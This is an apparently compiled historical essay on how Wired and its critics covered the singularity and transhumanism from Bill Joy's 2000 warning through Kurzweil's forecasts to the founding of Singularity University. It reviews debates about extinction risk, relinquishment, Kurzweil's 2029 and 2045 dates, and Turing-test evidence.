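# How Wired covered the singularity, 2001 to 2013

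## Bill Joy's warning and the replies to it, 2000 to 2001

In its April 2000 issue, Wired, an American magazine about technology and its effects on business, politics and culture, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a long essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics might make humans extinct. Computer scientists, inventors, journalists and philosophers argued with him for the next year.

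Two ideas lay behind the quarrel. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Transhumanism is the view that people may, and should, use technology to exceed their biological limits. Believers in one often believe in the other, but it is easy to hold one view without the other. Joy, for example, thought superintelligent machines were quite possible but opposed redesigning humanity.

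The warning surprised people largely because it appeared in Wired. Fred Turner, in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, traced the magazine to the circle around Stewart Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* had sold tools and ideas to the communes of the late 1960s. Kevin Kelly, Wired's founding executive editor, came from that circle and saw the world as interlocking information systems that were weakening the bureaucracies of the industrial age. The magazine presented a new elite that included Bill Gates, the libertarian writer George Gilder and the Republican congressman Newt Gingrich, who appeared on one cover. Louis Rossetto, the publisher, thought the only parallel to the coming social changes was "probably the discovery of fire", a remark that *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*, an essay on how historians write about the internet, treats as hyperbole.

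Critics had complained of this tone for years. The Tow Center's *Optimism or Boosterism?* quotes a 1994 attack in The Baffler, a magazine of cultural criticism, that called Wired "an aggressive apologist for the new Information capitalism". John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, were gentler. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they described Wired as a cheerleader for the digital age and called its shift "from cheering to warning" an important and surprising moment. They were judging a single essay that they were also answering, so their comment is weak evidence of any lasting change in the magazine.

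Wired magazine and the website Wired News had different owners when Joy's essay appeared. The publisher Condé Nast had bought the magazine about two years earlier, while another company owned Wired News from 1998 to 2006. Their coverage of Joy also differed. On 5 April 2000, with the essay still on the newsstands, Wired News ran a story headed "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'", which reported that Silicon Valley had paid little attention.

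### Joy's argument

Joy had led the design of Berkeley Unix, an influential operating system, helped develop the programming language Java, and co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. John Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay for the New York Times, noted that earlier warnings of this kind had mostly come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream. Joy also had a cheerful cover article in Fortune that month. He told Markoff that the Fortune piece dealt with the short term, while the Wired essay dealt with forces that would be harder to control.

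Joy's alarm began when he met Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had looked forward in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to people merging with their technology. Joy accepted Kurzweil's view of the pace of change but drew a darker conclusion. According to the passages quoted in Douglas Dixon's *Manifest Technology* (2000), a newspaper account of the essay, Joy expected molecular electronics to keep computers improving at their usual rate for another 30 years. By 2030, he thought, people could build large numbers of machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

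Joy explained what people would do with such machines most clearly in Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, from the same year. He said that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) were all becoming computational sciences. As design moved from the laboratory bench to the computer, the barrier to entry would fall and eventually vanish. Building a nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium, a refinery and, in practice, a government. For the new technologies, Joy wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them."

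Joy feared technologies that could copy themselves, because the harm could spread far beyond the first act. A bomb comes from a factory and somebody has to set it off, but a flu virus takes over part of the body it infects and makes more of itself. Joy described three such dangers. Somebody might engineer a "white plague", a disease that kills widely but selectively, as in a novel by Frank Herbert. Tiny self-copying machines might spread without limit and destroy living things, an outcome known as "gray goo". And once an intelligent robot existed, Joy thought it would be a small step to a robot species that could make improved copies of itself and compete with people for resources.

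In *Killjoy*, an April 2000 interview in Salon, Joy listed seven ways in which these technologies differed from nuclear ones. They moved faster, they amplified what one person could do, and their effects might be irreversible. Companies rather than armies were developing them, with great wealth at stake. Anyone with a good enough computer could use them, they blurred the line between machines and life, and nobody could predict in any detail where they would lead. Joy added elsewhere that attackers have the advantage over defenders, who have to stop every virus, including unknown ones.

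Joy was less settled about whom to fear. He told Salon that he worried about "crazy people", not companies. He told Casey Walker nearly the opposite, that a James Bond villain troubled him less than an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody had foreseen. The difference affects the remedy, because regulators can inspect a firm and a firm has something to lose. A lone poisoner with a computer is a different kind of problem, and most of the critics addressed that one.

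Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up certain lines of research because they are too dangerous. He saw the atomic bomb as a failure to learn from. The physicists who built it had let the work carry them along, and the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists have discussed arms control since 1957, began by his estimate some 15 years too late. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a better precedent. Relinquishment would require a verification system to police the ban and a strict code of ethics for scientists. He gave few details. He raised the idea of unpublished patents with Salon, then remarked that it sounded like Kafka, and he admitted to Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development.

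The press took up Joy's warning. Joel Garreau's *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (2000), in the Washington Post, reported that Joy foresaw "something like extinction" within two generations. The Register (2000), a British technology news site, called the essay well worth reading and complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on a single passage. In that passage, Joy quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed people with mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Joy called the killings criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning".

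### Would the machines come?

Joy told Salon on 10 April that nobody had seriously disputed his analysis, and that anyone who writes such an essay wishes above all for someone to prove it wrong. Some of those closest to robotics disputed only his pessimism. That month the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gathered a panel at Stanford, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", which drew about 1,000 people. Kelly, who had helped make Wired, recalls in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that he was on the panel with Joy and Kurzweil. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued there that intelligent machines would be a higher form of evolution, one to be proud of even if they wiped humanity out. Joy replied that human evolution had long been cultural and that societies choose what they will tolerate. For example, they pay for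 a safety net even though business might run more efficiently if the poor starved.

Brown and Duguid disputed Joy's analysis in the business magazine The Industry Standard three days after the Salon interview. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that without learning, common sense would stay out of reach for a long time. Talking machines, they said, worked only by avoiding the full complexity of human language. They thought computer science was about as far as it had ever been from a machine with the learning ability, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They saw software "bots" as complements to humanity rather than rivals, because bots were good at what people did badly, and vice versa.

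This was a fair description of the year 2000. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), a report on a conference at Carnegie Mellon that October, suggested that a student could probably still earn a doctorate there by designing a robot that could climb stairs without tripping. Moravec told the conference about Xavier, a 1990s robot that could map a corridor but could also get stuck under the leaf of a potted plant.

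Brown and Duguid's case against worrying about robots relied on machines being unable to learn, hold conversations or handle everyday common sense, and machines can now do all three. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, all chosen from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, so a gap remains. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Brown and Duguid also held that artificial life would remain a metaphor until it could survive a committee meeting, join a union or pass a law, which no exam of this kind tests.

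Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to Joy in a Technology Review column, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He wrote that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter, "let alone lead to self-replication". Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, answered that machines were already getting smarter, and gave the example of a conversation with a German speaker through software that translated both sides aloud. Dertouzos replied that his own laboratory had systems that understood speech as long as the caller stuck to the weather or to booking a flight, but he would not call them intelligent. He said nobody had any basis for asserting that machine intelligence would or would not arrive.

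Events since then have matched Kurzweil's predictions, though Dertouzos had not predicted otherwise. Dertouzos was right that speed alone proves nothing about intelligence. His advice to wait and see whether the dangers were more than imaginary was weaker, because Joy was warning about harm that nobody could undo, and waiting is a poor policy towards such harm.

Raj Reddy, founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, said at the October conference that none of the predictions would come true because society would not spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities. His assumption about spending proved wrong in the 2020s for artificial intelligence, if not for robots with bodies.

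These doubts about intelligent machines also failed to address much of Joy's warning. An engineered plague, the most immediate danger he described, doesn't require a thinking machine. Kurzweil made this point to Dertouzos, noting that software viruses copy themselves well without being very intelligent.

### Would society hold them back?

Brown and Duguid also argued that Joy saw technology as a juggernaut because he had left people out of the picture. Forecasters in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable until about 1999, when boycotts and protests made their makers pull back and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid wrote that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though everything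 after the first step were trivial.

Brown and Duguid (2001) addressed self-replication in *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their reply. They argued that a replicator depends on its surroundings. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently, for example, destroys its own means of spreading. People can also change those surroundings, as they did with sanitary codes and hand washing. Brown and Duguid expected artificial replicators to be feeble at first and to function only in controlled conditions. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000, asked to rate from zero to five the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, had collectively answered zero. That rating shows the mood of the profession at the time, but it is weak evidence about whether robots will displace people.

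The social argument has held up better than the one about five-year-olds, but it answers only half of Joy's warning. Protest works on nuclear plants and seed companies because they are large and visible and need licences or customers. Joy claimed that the new technologies would escape this pressure because a small group could use them out of sight. Brown and Duguid's best reply was that laboratories belong to networks in which people watch one another and share the knowledge needed for countermeasures. They conceded that the release of a damaging organism, by accident or malice, would still be grave, and doubted only that it would wipe out humanity.

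They also thought Joy's warning could help prevent what he feared. Thomas Malthus, who predicted around 1800 that population would outrun food, was wrong partly because people acted on his warning. They hoped Joy would be wrong in the same way, and they called for new institutions to make that happen. In July 2000 Sid Karin, who directed a national partnership for scientific computing, similarly disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but thought the discussion invaluable. Karin asked why Joy had singled out three technologies when computing, his and Joy's own field, already posed hard questions, such as whether to implant tracking chips in small children.

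### Could anyone relinquish?

Few people defended relinquishment, and the attacks on it hardly depended on what machines could do in 2000. Virginia Postrel, in Reason's *Joy, to the World*, granted that the technologies could be "genuinely scary" but objected to the policing a ban would require. If anyone can do the work anywhere, enforcing a ban means inspecting every garage, basement and bathroom on a planet of six billion people. Joy had written that humanity could decide what to give up if it could agree, as a species, on what it wanted. Postrel replied that it cannot agree, so everything that depends on such agreement fails.

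Postrel also disputed Joy's comparison of his essay to Albert Einstein's 1939 letter, which alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. She pointed out that Einstein did not advise Roosevelt to renounce the bomb or shut down atomic physics, and that nobody could count on the Nazis to stop too. She preferred resilience, meaning as many ways as possible of recovering from a disaster. The United States, for example, gave up biological weapons but kept inoculating its soldiers.

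This was the most damaging reply, and it still holds against a total ban, but it does not solve Joy's problem. If no authority can watch every basement, none can catch the person building a plague in one, so Postrel had to rely on defences that Joy expected attackers to overcome.

Transhumanists also objected on principle. The philosopher Max More replied for the Extropy Institute in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that a partial ban would disarm responsible people and leave the knowledge with the hateful and the ambitious. In response to Joy's fear of extinction, he argued that ageing and death already destroy humanity one person at a time, and that the research Joy wanted to stop might end that. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, More thought it might still be wrong, because he valued the search for knowledge and the overcoming of human limits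 above safety. Readers who do not share that ranking have little reason to accept this last argument. More was also sure that genetic engineering was an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, but he offered no argument for this. He did grant that his own side had to keep working on the danger of an "unfriendly" superintelligence.

Kurzweil's position was the closest to Joy's. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) recalled that he often defended Joy in public debates against people who thought the dangers far-fetched. He rejected only the breadth of the relinquishment Joy proposed. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of a drive throughout industry to make things smaller, not a single project that a government could cancel, and that a ban would push it underground, into the hands of terrorists among others. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead.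 Engineers would agree either not to build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment or to use a "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator must fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. Regulators, police surveillance by computer and technical defences would deal with the remaining risks.

Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses as evidence. People had once feared that these would destroy the networks they lived in, but defences had kept the damage below a tenth of one per cent of the benefit. He reasoned that people would try much harder to stop deadlier replicators. Perhaps they would, but the victims of a plague can't be restored from a copy as a computer can. Kurzweil also noted that the broadcast architecture, his neatest safeguard, was impossible in biology as it stood, so it did not cover the danger that he and Joy both thought nearest. More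 supported voluntary limits, but had observed that they bind only the people who accept them.

Kurzweil asked, as a rhetorical question, whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technology. Joy, who was by then speaking in public about once a week, was prepared to answer it. A press report from early 2001, which survives on a mailing list under the subject line *Re: Bill Joy again*, describes a talk in San Francisco at which he suggested that scientists should perhaps stop manipulating genes, even where a new therapy might save a child from incurable cancer. "No, we don't have to fix it," he said, if the consequences for society were dire. He had said as much to other audiences, and people had walked out.

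## Kurzweil's forecasts and their reception, 2001 to 2010

Wired ran a short profile of Kurzweil, "Kurzweil's Law" by P. Boutin, early in the decade, probably in 2001. The Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil discusses singularity in Wired* quotes several lines of it. Boutin wrote that Kurzweil combined many technological trends into one accelerating curve, which "flies off the charts" where the rate of change becomes infinite. The tone was friendly and a little amused. Boutin expected a book the following year in which Kurzweil would argue that this change was unstoppable, economically powerful "and cool". The book did not appear until 2005, and in it Kurzweil described a singularity without any infinities.

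### The case for 2029 and 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) based his forecasts on the law of accelerating returns. He argued that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next.

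Kurzweil did not claim to know which company or design would win. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he compared technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but thermodynamics predicts the behaviour of the whole very well. The comparison makes his law seem better founded than it is, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules, whereas Kurzweil relied on more than 40 graphs of past trends.

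Kurzweil also held that the overall pace of technical change doubles every decade. Kevin Kelly reprinted an example with his review, *The Singularity is Near* (2006). A Nobel laureate had said in a debate that self-copying nanomachines were 100 years away. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take 100 years at the current pace, but expected the pace to increase enough to finish it in 25. Ten years at twice the current pace, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100 years of work. However, this calculation uses the pace reached at the end of each decade for the whole decade. If the pace rises smoothly, the work takes about 30 years.

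Kurzweil had written that the world would make 20 years of progress, at the pace of 2000, in the next 14 years, and then the same again in seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess argued that continuing this series soon leads to absurdity. If each interval is half the one before, they total at most 28 years, so infinite progress would arrive by 2028. But if the pace of progress doubles every decade, the intervals don't keep halving. The third would last about four and a half years, and progress would never become infinite. Bess's broader objection, that no exponential growth can last in practice, is harder to answer.

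Kurzweil began his forecast of human-level AI with hardware. He estimated that matching every region of the brain would take about 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations per second, though some estimates were 100 times lower. The fastest supercomputers of 2005 ran at 10^14. He expected them to reach 10^16 around 2010, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020 and a thousand times as much by 2030. Allowing for software too, he predicted human-level AI at the end of the 2020s. He predicted the singularity for 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year alone to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

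An error in the estimate for the brain makes little difference on such a curve. If the true figure is 100 times higher, seven more doublings cover the gap, or seven years at one doubling a year. The doubling time matters far more. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so a billionfold gain takes about 30 doublings. A gain that starts in 2005 is complete in about 2035 at one doubling a year, but in about 2065 at one every two years. Kurzweil said that the power of information technology doubled about every year, by measures such as price-performance and bandwidth. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, describes a slower rate. In a 2005 review of the book, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), the economist John Quiggin gave its doubling time as 18 months to two years.

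This arithmetic covers the number of calculations but not what the computer does with them. Kurzweil himself observed that the controversy had moved from hardware to algorithms. He proposed copying the brain's methods. The resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen brain regions, and IBM was simulating about 10,000 cortical neurons. He called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

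Those models did not arrive on time. Engineers instead taught machines to converse by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil was right that computing power would matter a great deal, since this training uses so much of it. His forecast for 2029 could still prove correct, even if he was wrong about the method.

Quiggin mainly objected that Kurzweil had generalised from computing to everything else. He pointed out that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that his review copy took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. Kurzweil replied to such examples that everything of value would eventually become an information technology. Progress in transport and medicine since 2005 has been much closer to Quiggin's view than to Kurzweil's.

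### Agreement with Joy about danger

Kurzweil gave a chapter of the book to the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics but, as in 2000, opposed giving up whole fields of research. He now described the threat of an engineered virus as "already here", and he had asked Congress for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to create a rapid response to new viruses.

Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, liked the book but complained that Kurzweil described the threats from genes and nanomachines in detail, along with possible defences, without doing the same for intelligent machines. Kurzweil did include a section on protection from "unfriendly" AI, so Hibbard was objecting to its quality.

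Kurzweil and Joy agreed enough about biology to write an article together. In *A recipe for destruction*, published in the New York Times on 17 October, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) attacked the American government for putting the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus in a public database. The virus had killed about 50 million people. They called the decision "extremely foolish" and the genome "the design of a weapon of mass destruction". They wrote that an atomic bomb in a modern city might kill a million people, while a contagious virus might kill tens of millions.

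Supporters of publication said the data would help scientists detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy replied that scientists could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why the virus was so virulent, and share the full sequence only with colleagues who gave security assurances. They wanted international agreements to limit such publications, as well as a new Manhattan Project for defence against viruses. They admitted that it was too late to keep this sequence secret.

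The article's proposed limits on publication clearly reflect Joy's influence, and its call for defences reflects Kurzweil's. In 2000 Joy had considered unpublished patents but dropped the idea almost immediately. The two men could agree on the 1918 flu genome because the case was narrow enough to restrict publishing the genome without restricting the research. Someone would still have to decide which scientists to trust, and the article did not specify what role governments, scientific societies and industry should play. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, pointed out that the same argument would one day apply to artificial molecular machines.

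### Transhumanism and its interpreters

Organised groups already shared Kurzweil's hope of merging with machines. The Extropy Institute, whose leader Max More had also replied to Joy, held its fourth conference at Berkeley in 1999, and European transhumanists met in London in July 2000. Another group was the World Transhumanist Association, which later renamed itself Humanity+. A transhumanist FAQ defined a transhuman as a "transitional human" and a posthuman as a descendant of humans whom technology had changed so much that they were no longer human. Some transhumanists looked forward to living without bodies, as patterns of information on computer networks.

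Bendle (2002), in *Teleportation, Cyborgs and the Posthuman Ideology*, treated all this as a symptom of digital capitalism. He drew on the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, who held that an ideology works by addressing people until they recognise themselves in it. Bendle argued that transhumanists had learned to see themselves as information that happened to have a body, and so lost sight of the exploitative economy in which they lived. He particularly disliked More's use of "we". More wrote as if he spoke for all humanity, but Bendle thought he spoke for a small, affluent minority, and certainly not for the millions of Africans dying of AIDS.

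Bendle named Kurzweil and Kelly among the movement's representatives and Wired among its journals. This is good evidence of the magazine's reputation among its critics, but weaker evidence of what it printed. He defined the movement broadly, and his list of organisations includes both the American Cryonics Society and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, compared the same beliefs with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecy. He found that in both, the present world frustrates the good, a new one is coming soon and inevitably, and the saved will enter it in better bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil replaced God with evolution and the angelic body with a computer. Kurzweil himself wrote that evolution moves towards the qualities people ascribe to God, and called escape from the limits of biology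 "an essentially spiritual undertaking".

Geraci also showed how widely these ideas had spread. A US congressional committee report discussed the singularity in 2007, and Rolling Stone profiled Kurzweil in February 2009. In Geraci's own survey, 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind, though he recruited them through hobby websites, so they may have been unusually keen. He thought the religious pattern mattered whether or not the predictions were plausible, because it influenced public expectations and government funding. It was sensible to limit his argument in this way, because a forecast that resembles a prophecy can still come true.

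### Wired, Kelly and the sceptics

Kelly's view of *The Singularity Is Near* was more mixed than his best-known words about it suggest. In a January 2006 review on his own website, he called its claims "plausible in small detail" and outrageous as a whole, and predicted that it would be among the most cited books of the decade. Penguin Random House used the passage as an endorsement in *Praise for The Singularity Is Near* and attributed it to "Kevin Kelly, founder of Wired", which associated the magazine with the praise. But Kelly had praised it as a book that had to be answered, and he compared it to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which is famous for predicting famines that did not happen.

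Kelly gave his own answer within a few months, arguing in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the singularity is an illusion produced by the way people draw and read graphs. From any point on an exponential curve, the recent past looks steep and the distant past looks flat. People in 1900 or 1950 could have drawn the same graph with themselves at the start of the steep rise. Kelly added that some of Kurzweil's charts used scales on which any steady exponential seems to shoot up to infinity "just about now".

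Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that he had been thinking of a black hole's event horizon, past which an outside observer can hardly see, and had never meant infinity. This corrects Boutin's early profile as well as Kelly, but it only partly answers the objection, because on a smooth curve that horizon stays the same distance ahead and nobody crosses it. Kurzweil had a better defence available, since he had tied 2029 and 2045 to definite levels of machine ability, and a curve can reach such a level in a particular year even if it has no bend there.

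Kelly raised a different objection in a late 2008 essay on what he called "thinkism". He said that believers in a sudden singularity confused intelligence with work, assuming that a sufficiently clever machine could cure cancer and even death in a few years just by thinking about them. He also noted that Kurzweil, who was taking 250 pills a day, would have to live to 97 to see 2045. Kelly has not changed his mind since. He told Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, that people recognise a singularity only in retrospect, as with the invention of language. He found it "kind of silly" to expect AI to bring either heaven or extinction and nothing in between.

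In March 2008 Wired published a longer profile of Kurzweil, by Gary Wolf. *Singularity Watch*, a short item in the religious journal First Things, described the profile's subject as Kurzweil's "bid for immortality" and contrasted the profile with a special issue that the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published that June. First Things drew this contrast itself. Glenn Zorpette complained of "respectful and essentially credulous articles in the science press" in *Waiting for the Rapture*, his introduction to the special issue, but did not name Wired.

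Zorpette asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's promise of indefinite life, and replied, "Because we all know it's wrong." This is a weak argument. He made two better ones: the predicted breakthroughs always fell conveniently within the predictors' own lifetimes, and neuroscientists knew almost nothing about how the brain produces consciousness. Several of his contributors thought that a machine would one day be conscious, but doubted that anyone then alive would be able to upload their mind into one. According to Geraci, nearly all of them thought a computer equal to the brain was centuries away. That estimate now looks far too long for intelligence, though ignorance about consciousness remains a good reason to doubt that people can upload their minds.

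Wired made fun of such hopes in August 2010. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The futures that don't need us, that didn't happen* describes a cover story, "The Future that Didn't Happen", in which the comedian Will Ferrell led readers through about two dozen much-advertised inventions that had failed to appear. Other writers in the package briefly covered designer babies, personalised medicine and the singularity. The center, which is wary of human genetic engineering, thought their coverage was accurate. The singularity was an odd choice, since Kurzweil had predicted it for 2045.

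John Horgan, a science journalist who had debated Kurzweil in 2008, was angrier. In his 2010 Scientific American blog post *Singularity Schtick*, he called belief in the singularity a cult and scolded the New York Times for treating it with respect because clever people held it. He focused on Kurzweil's claim that the brain is much simpler than it looks. Kurzweil reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to about 50 million bytes, an amount engineers can handle. Horgan replied that neuroscience and genetics kept uncovering more complexity. He argued that medicine had gained little from the human genome ten years after its first draft, and that treatments for Alzheimer's disease kept failing.

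Horgan was right to expect slow progress in medicine. Kurzweil's argument also had a gap, because a brain develops from a genome only with a living cell, a body and years of experience, none of which appears in the 50 million bytes. Machine intelligence did not require engineers to copy the brain, so neither man's view of the brain settled whether it was possible.

### The forecasts in late 2026

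Kurzweil still stands by his dates of 2029 and 2045, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report from September. The report gives his forecast as up to a millionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045, while *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as promising a billionfold increase. At one doubling a year, that thousandfold difference would take ten years. The 2025 work also notes that in 2010 Kurzweil scored his own past predictions at 86 per cent, and that some independent estimates were much lower.

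Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in 1999. In *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, Orf (2026) writes that Kurzweil tied it to computers capable of a trillion operations per second. That threshold can't explain the date, because by Kurzweil's own account supercomputers were already 100 times faster in 2005.

In 2002 Kurzweil made a bet that provides a clearer test. He wagered that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, wagered that none would. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. In Alan Turing's test, judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out demanding rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least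 two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

Kurzweil has been careful about claiming victory. When the organisers of a 2014 contest declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he said that he had not won, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provided much stronger evidence in March 2025. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, and the results of so short a test evidently depend a good deal on the machine's manner. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona.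 Without such instructions, the related model GPT-4o managed only 21 per cent, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. They concluded that it was premature to claim a machine had passed. But they tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, so their result is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Neither experiment used the two-hour interviews that the bet requires. On the prediction site Metaculus, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 per cent.

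Kurzweil has also predicted that by 2029 AI will do everything that any human can do. Winning would not establish this, because it is a much larger claim than that AI can hold a convincing conversation.

His medical forecasts have fared worse. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when doctors would overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing. He expected robots the size of blood cells to follow in the 2020s. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, reports that Kurzweil now expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2032, the point at which science adds at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. Gefen found that scientists were intrigued but far from convinced.

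## Singularity University and Kurzweil's move to Google, 2008 to 2013

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* also led to a school. One of its readers was Peter Diamandis, a physician who chaired the X Prize Foundation, which offers large cash prizes for technical feats such as private spaceflight. According to Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?*, he proposed a new kind of university to Kurzweil over dinner. Unreasonable Group's *Singularity University* dates the proposal to April 2007. The school's FAQ, quoted in Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, mentions an exploratory meeting that November.

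Singularity University's founding meeting took place on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. The organisers asked attendees to keep it secret until a public announcement, but the technology critic Nicholas Carr obtained a group photograph and described the day on his blog, Rough Type. The speakers included Google's co-founder Larry Page and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to defeat ageing. One of Carr's readers noticed that Bill Joy was missing. Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired, was in the audience, so he knew about the school months before the public did, but his attendance doesn't show what he thought of it.

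Kurzweil announced Singularity University on 3 February 2009 at TED, an expensive invitation-only conference in California. Headlines named NASA and Google together as its backers. Google gave money and became the first "corporate founder", while NASA leased the school space in its research park at Ames. In its announcement, NASA (2009) at first described Pete Worden, the director of Ames, as one of the founders. The agency later clarified that Worden had hosted the September meeting and his staff had offered suggestions, but that no NASA employee helped to run the school or had a financial interest in it.

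### The courses

The school's launch announcement, *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (SpaceRef, 2009), promised a nine-week summer course for graduate students. The course covered ten fields, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, energy, space, law and finance. During the rest of the year, chief executives could take a three-day course and managers a ten-day one. The founders borrowed the format from the International Space University, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1987. That university's president and one of its co-founders helped found the new school.

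The summer course cost $25,000. Diamandis expected about 120 students a year, but Scientific American's *Singularity University* reported that the first class would have about 40, with 120 hoped for the following summer. By 2013 the course lasted ten weeks and took 80 students a year. The announced lecturers included Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked for Google; George Smoot, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist; and Will Wright, creator of the computer game The Sims.

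A week-long executive course later cost $14,500, according to Orlotti (2018), nearly six times the weekly price of the summer course. The school presented the summer course as its main offering, but the executive courses had obvious commercial promise.

### From a forecast to "grand challenges"

Kurzweil's book had forecast the singularity for 2045. Singularity University's launch announcement did not mention machines surpassing human intelligence, and artificial intelligence shared one of the ten fields with robotics. The founders still relied on the law of accelerating returns, but applied it to practical problems. Kurzweil said that only technologies improving at an exponential rate had "the scale to address the major challenges of humanity", including energy, the environment, disease and poverty.

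The time scale also shrank. Diamandis promised executives a "forward-looking radar" for the next five to ten years, about as far ahead as many companies plan. The school now explains its name partly as a promise to help leaders "see beyond the horizon", although in Kurzweil's comparison of the singularity to a black hole, what lies beyond the horizon can't be seen.

The school's programme did not depend on Kurzweil's forecast that machines would match people by 2029. An engineer can use cheap computing to improve a water filter without believing that forecast. Some of the companies that came out of the school were similarly practical. Matternet, started by a group there in 2011, planned to deliver goods by drone in countries without good roads, and Getaround helped people rent out their cars.

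However, the programme shared the weakness that John Quiggin had found in Kurzweil's book. Hunger and poverty depend on land, wages and governments as well as on technology. A school that promises to tackle them with exponential technologies has to show that a lack of technology is the main obstacle, which isn't true of many of these problems.

Singularity University gave Joy's fears a small place. "Policy, law and ethics" was one of its ten fields, and at the founding meeting Diamandis had spoken of guiding the technologies "to the best benefit of humanity and its environment". But the public message was mostly about problems entrepreneurs could solve, with little about the harm they might cause.

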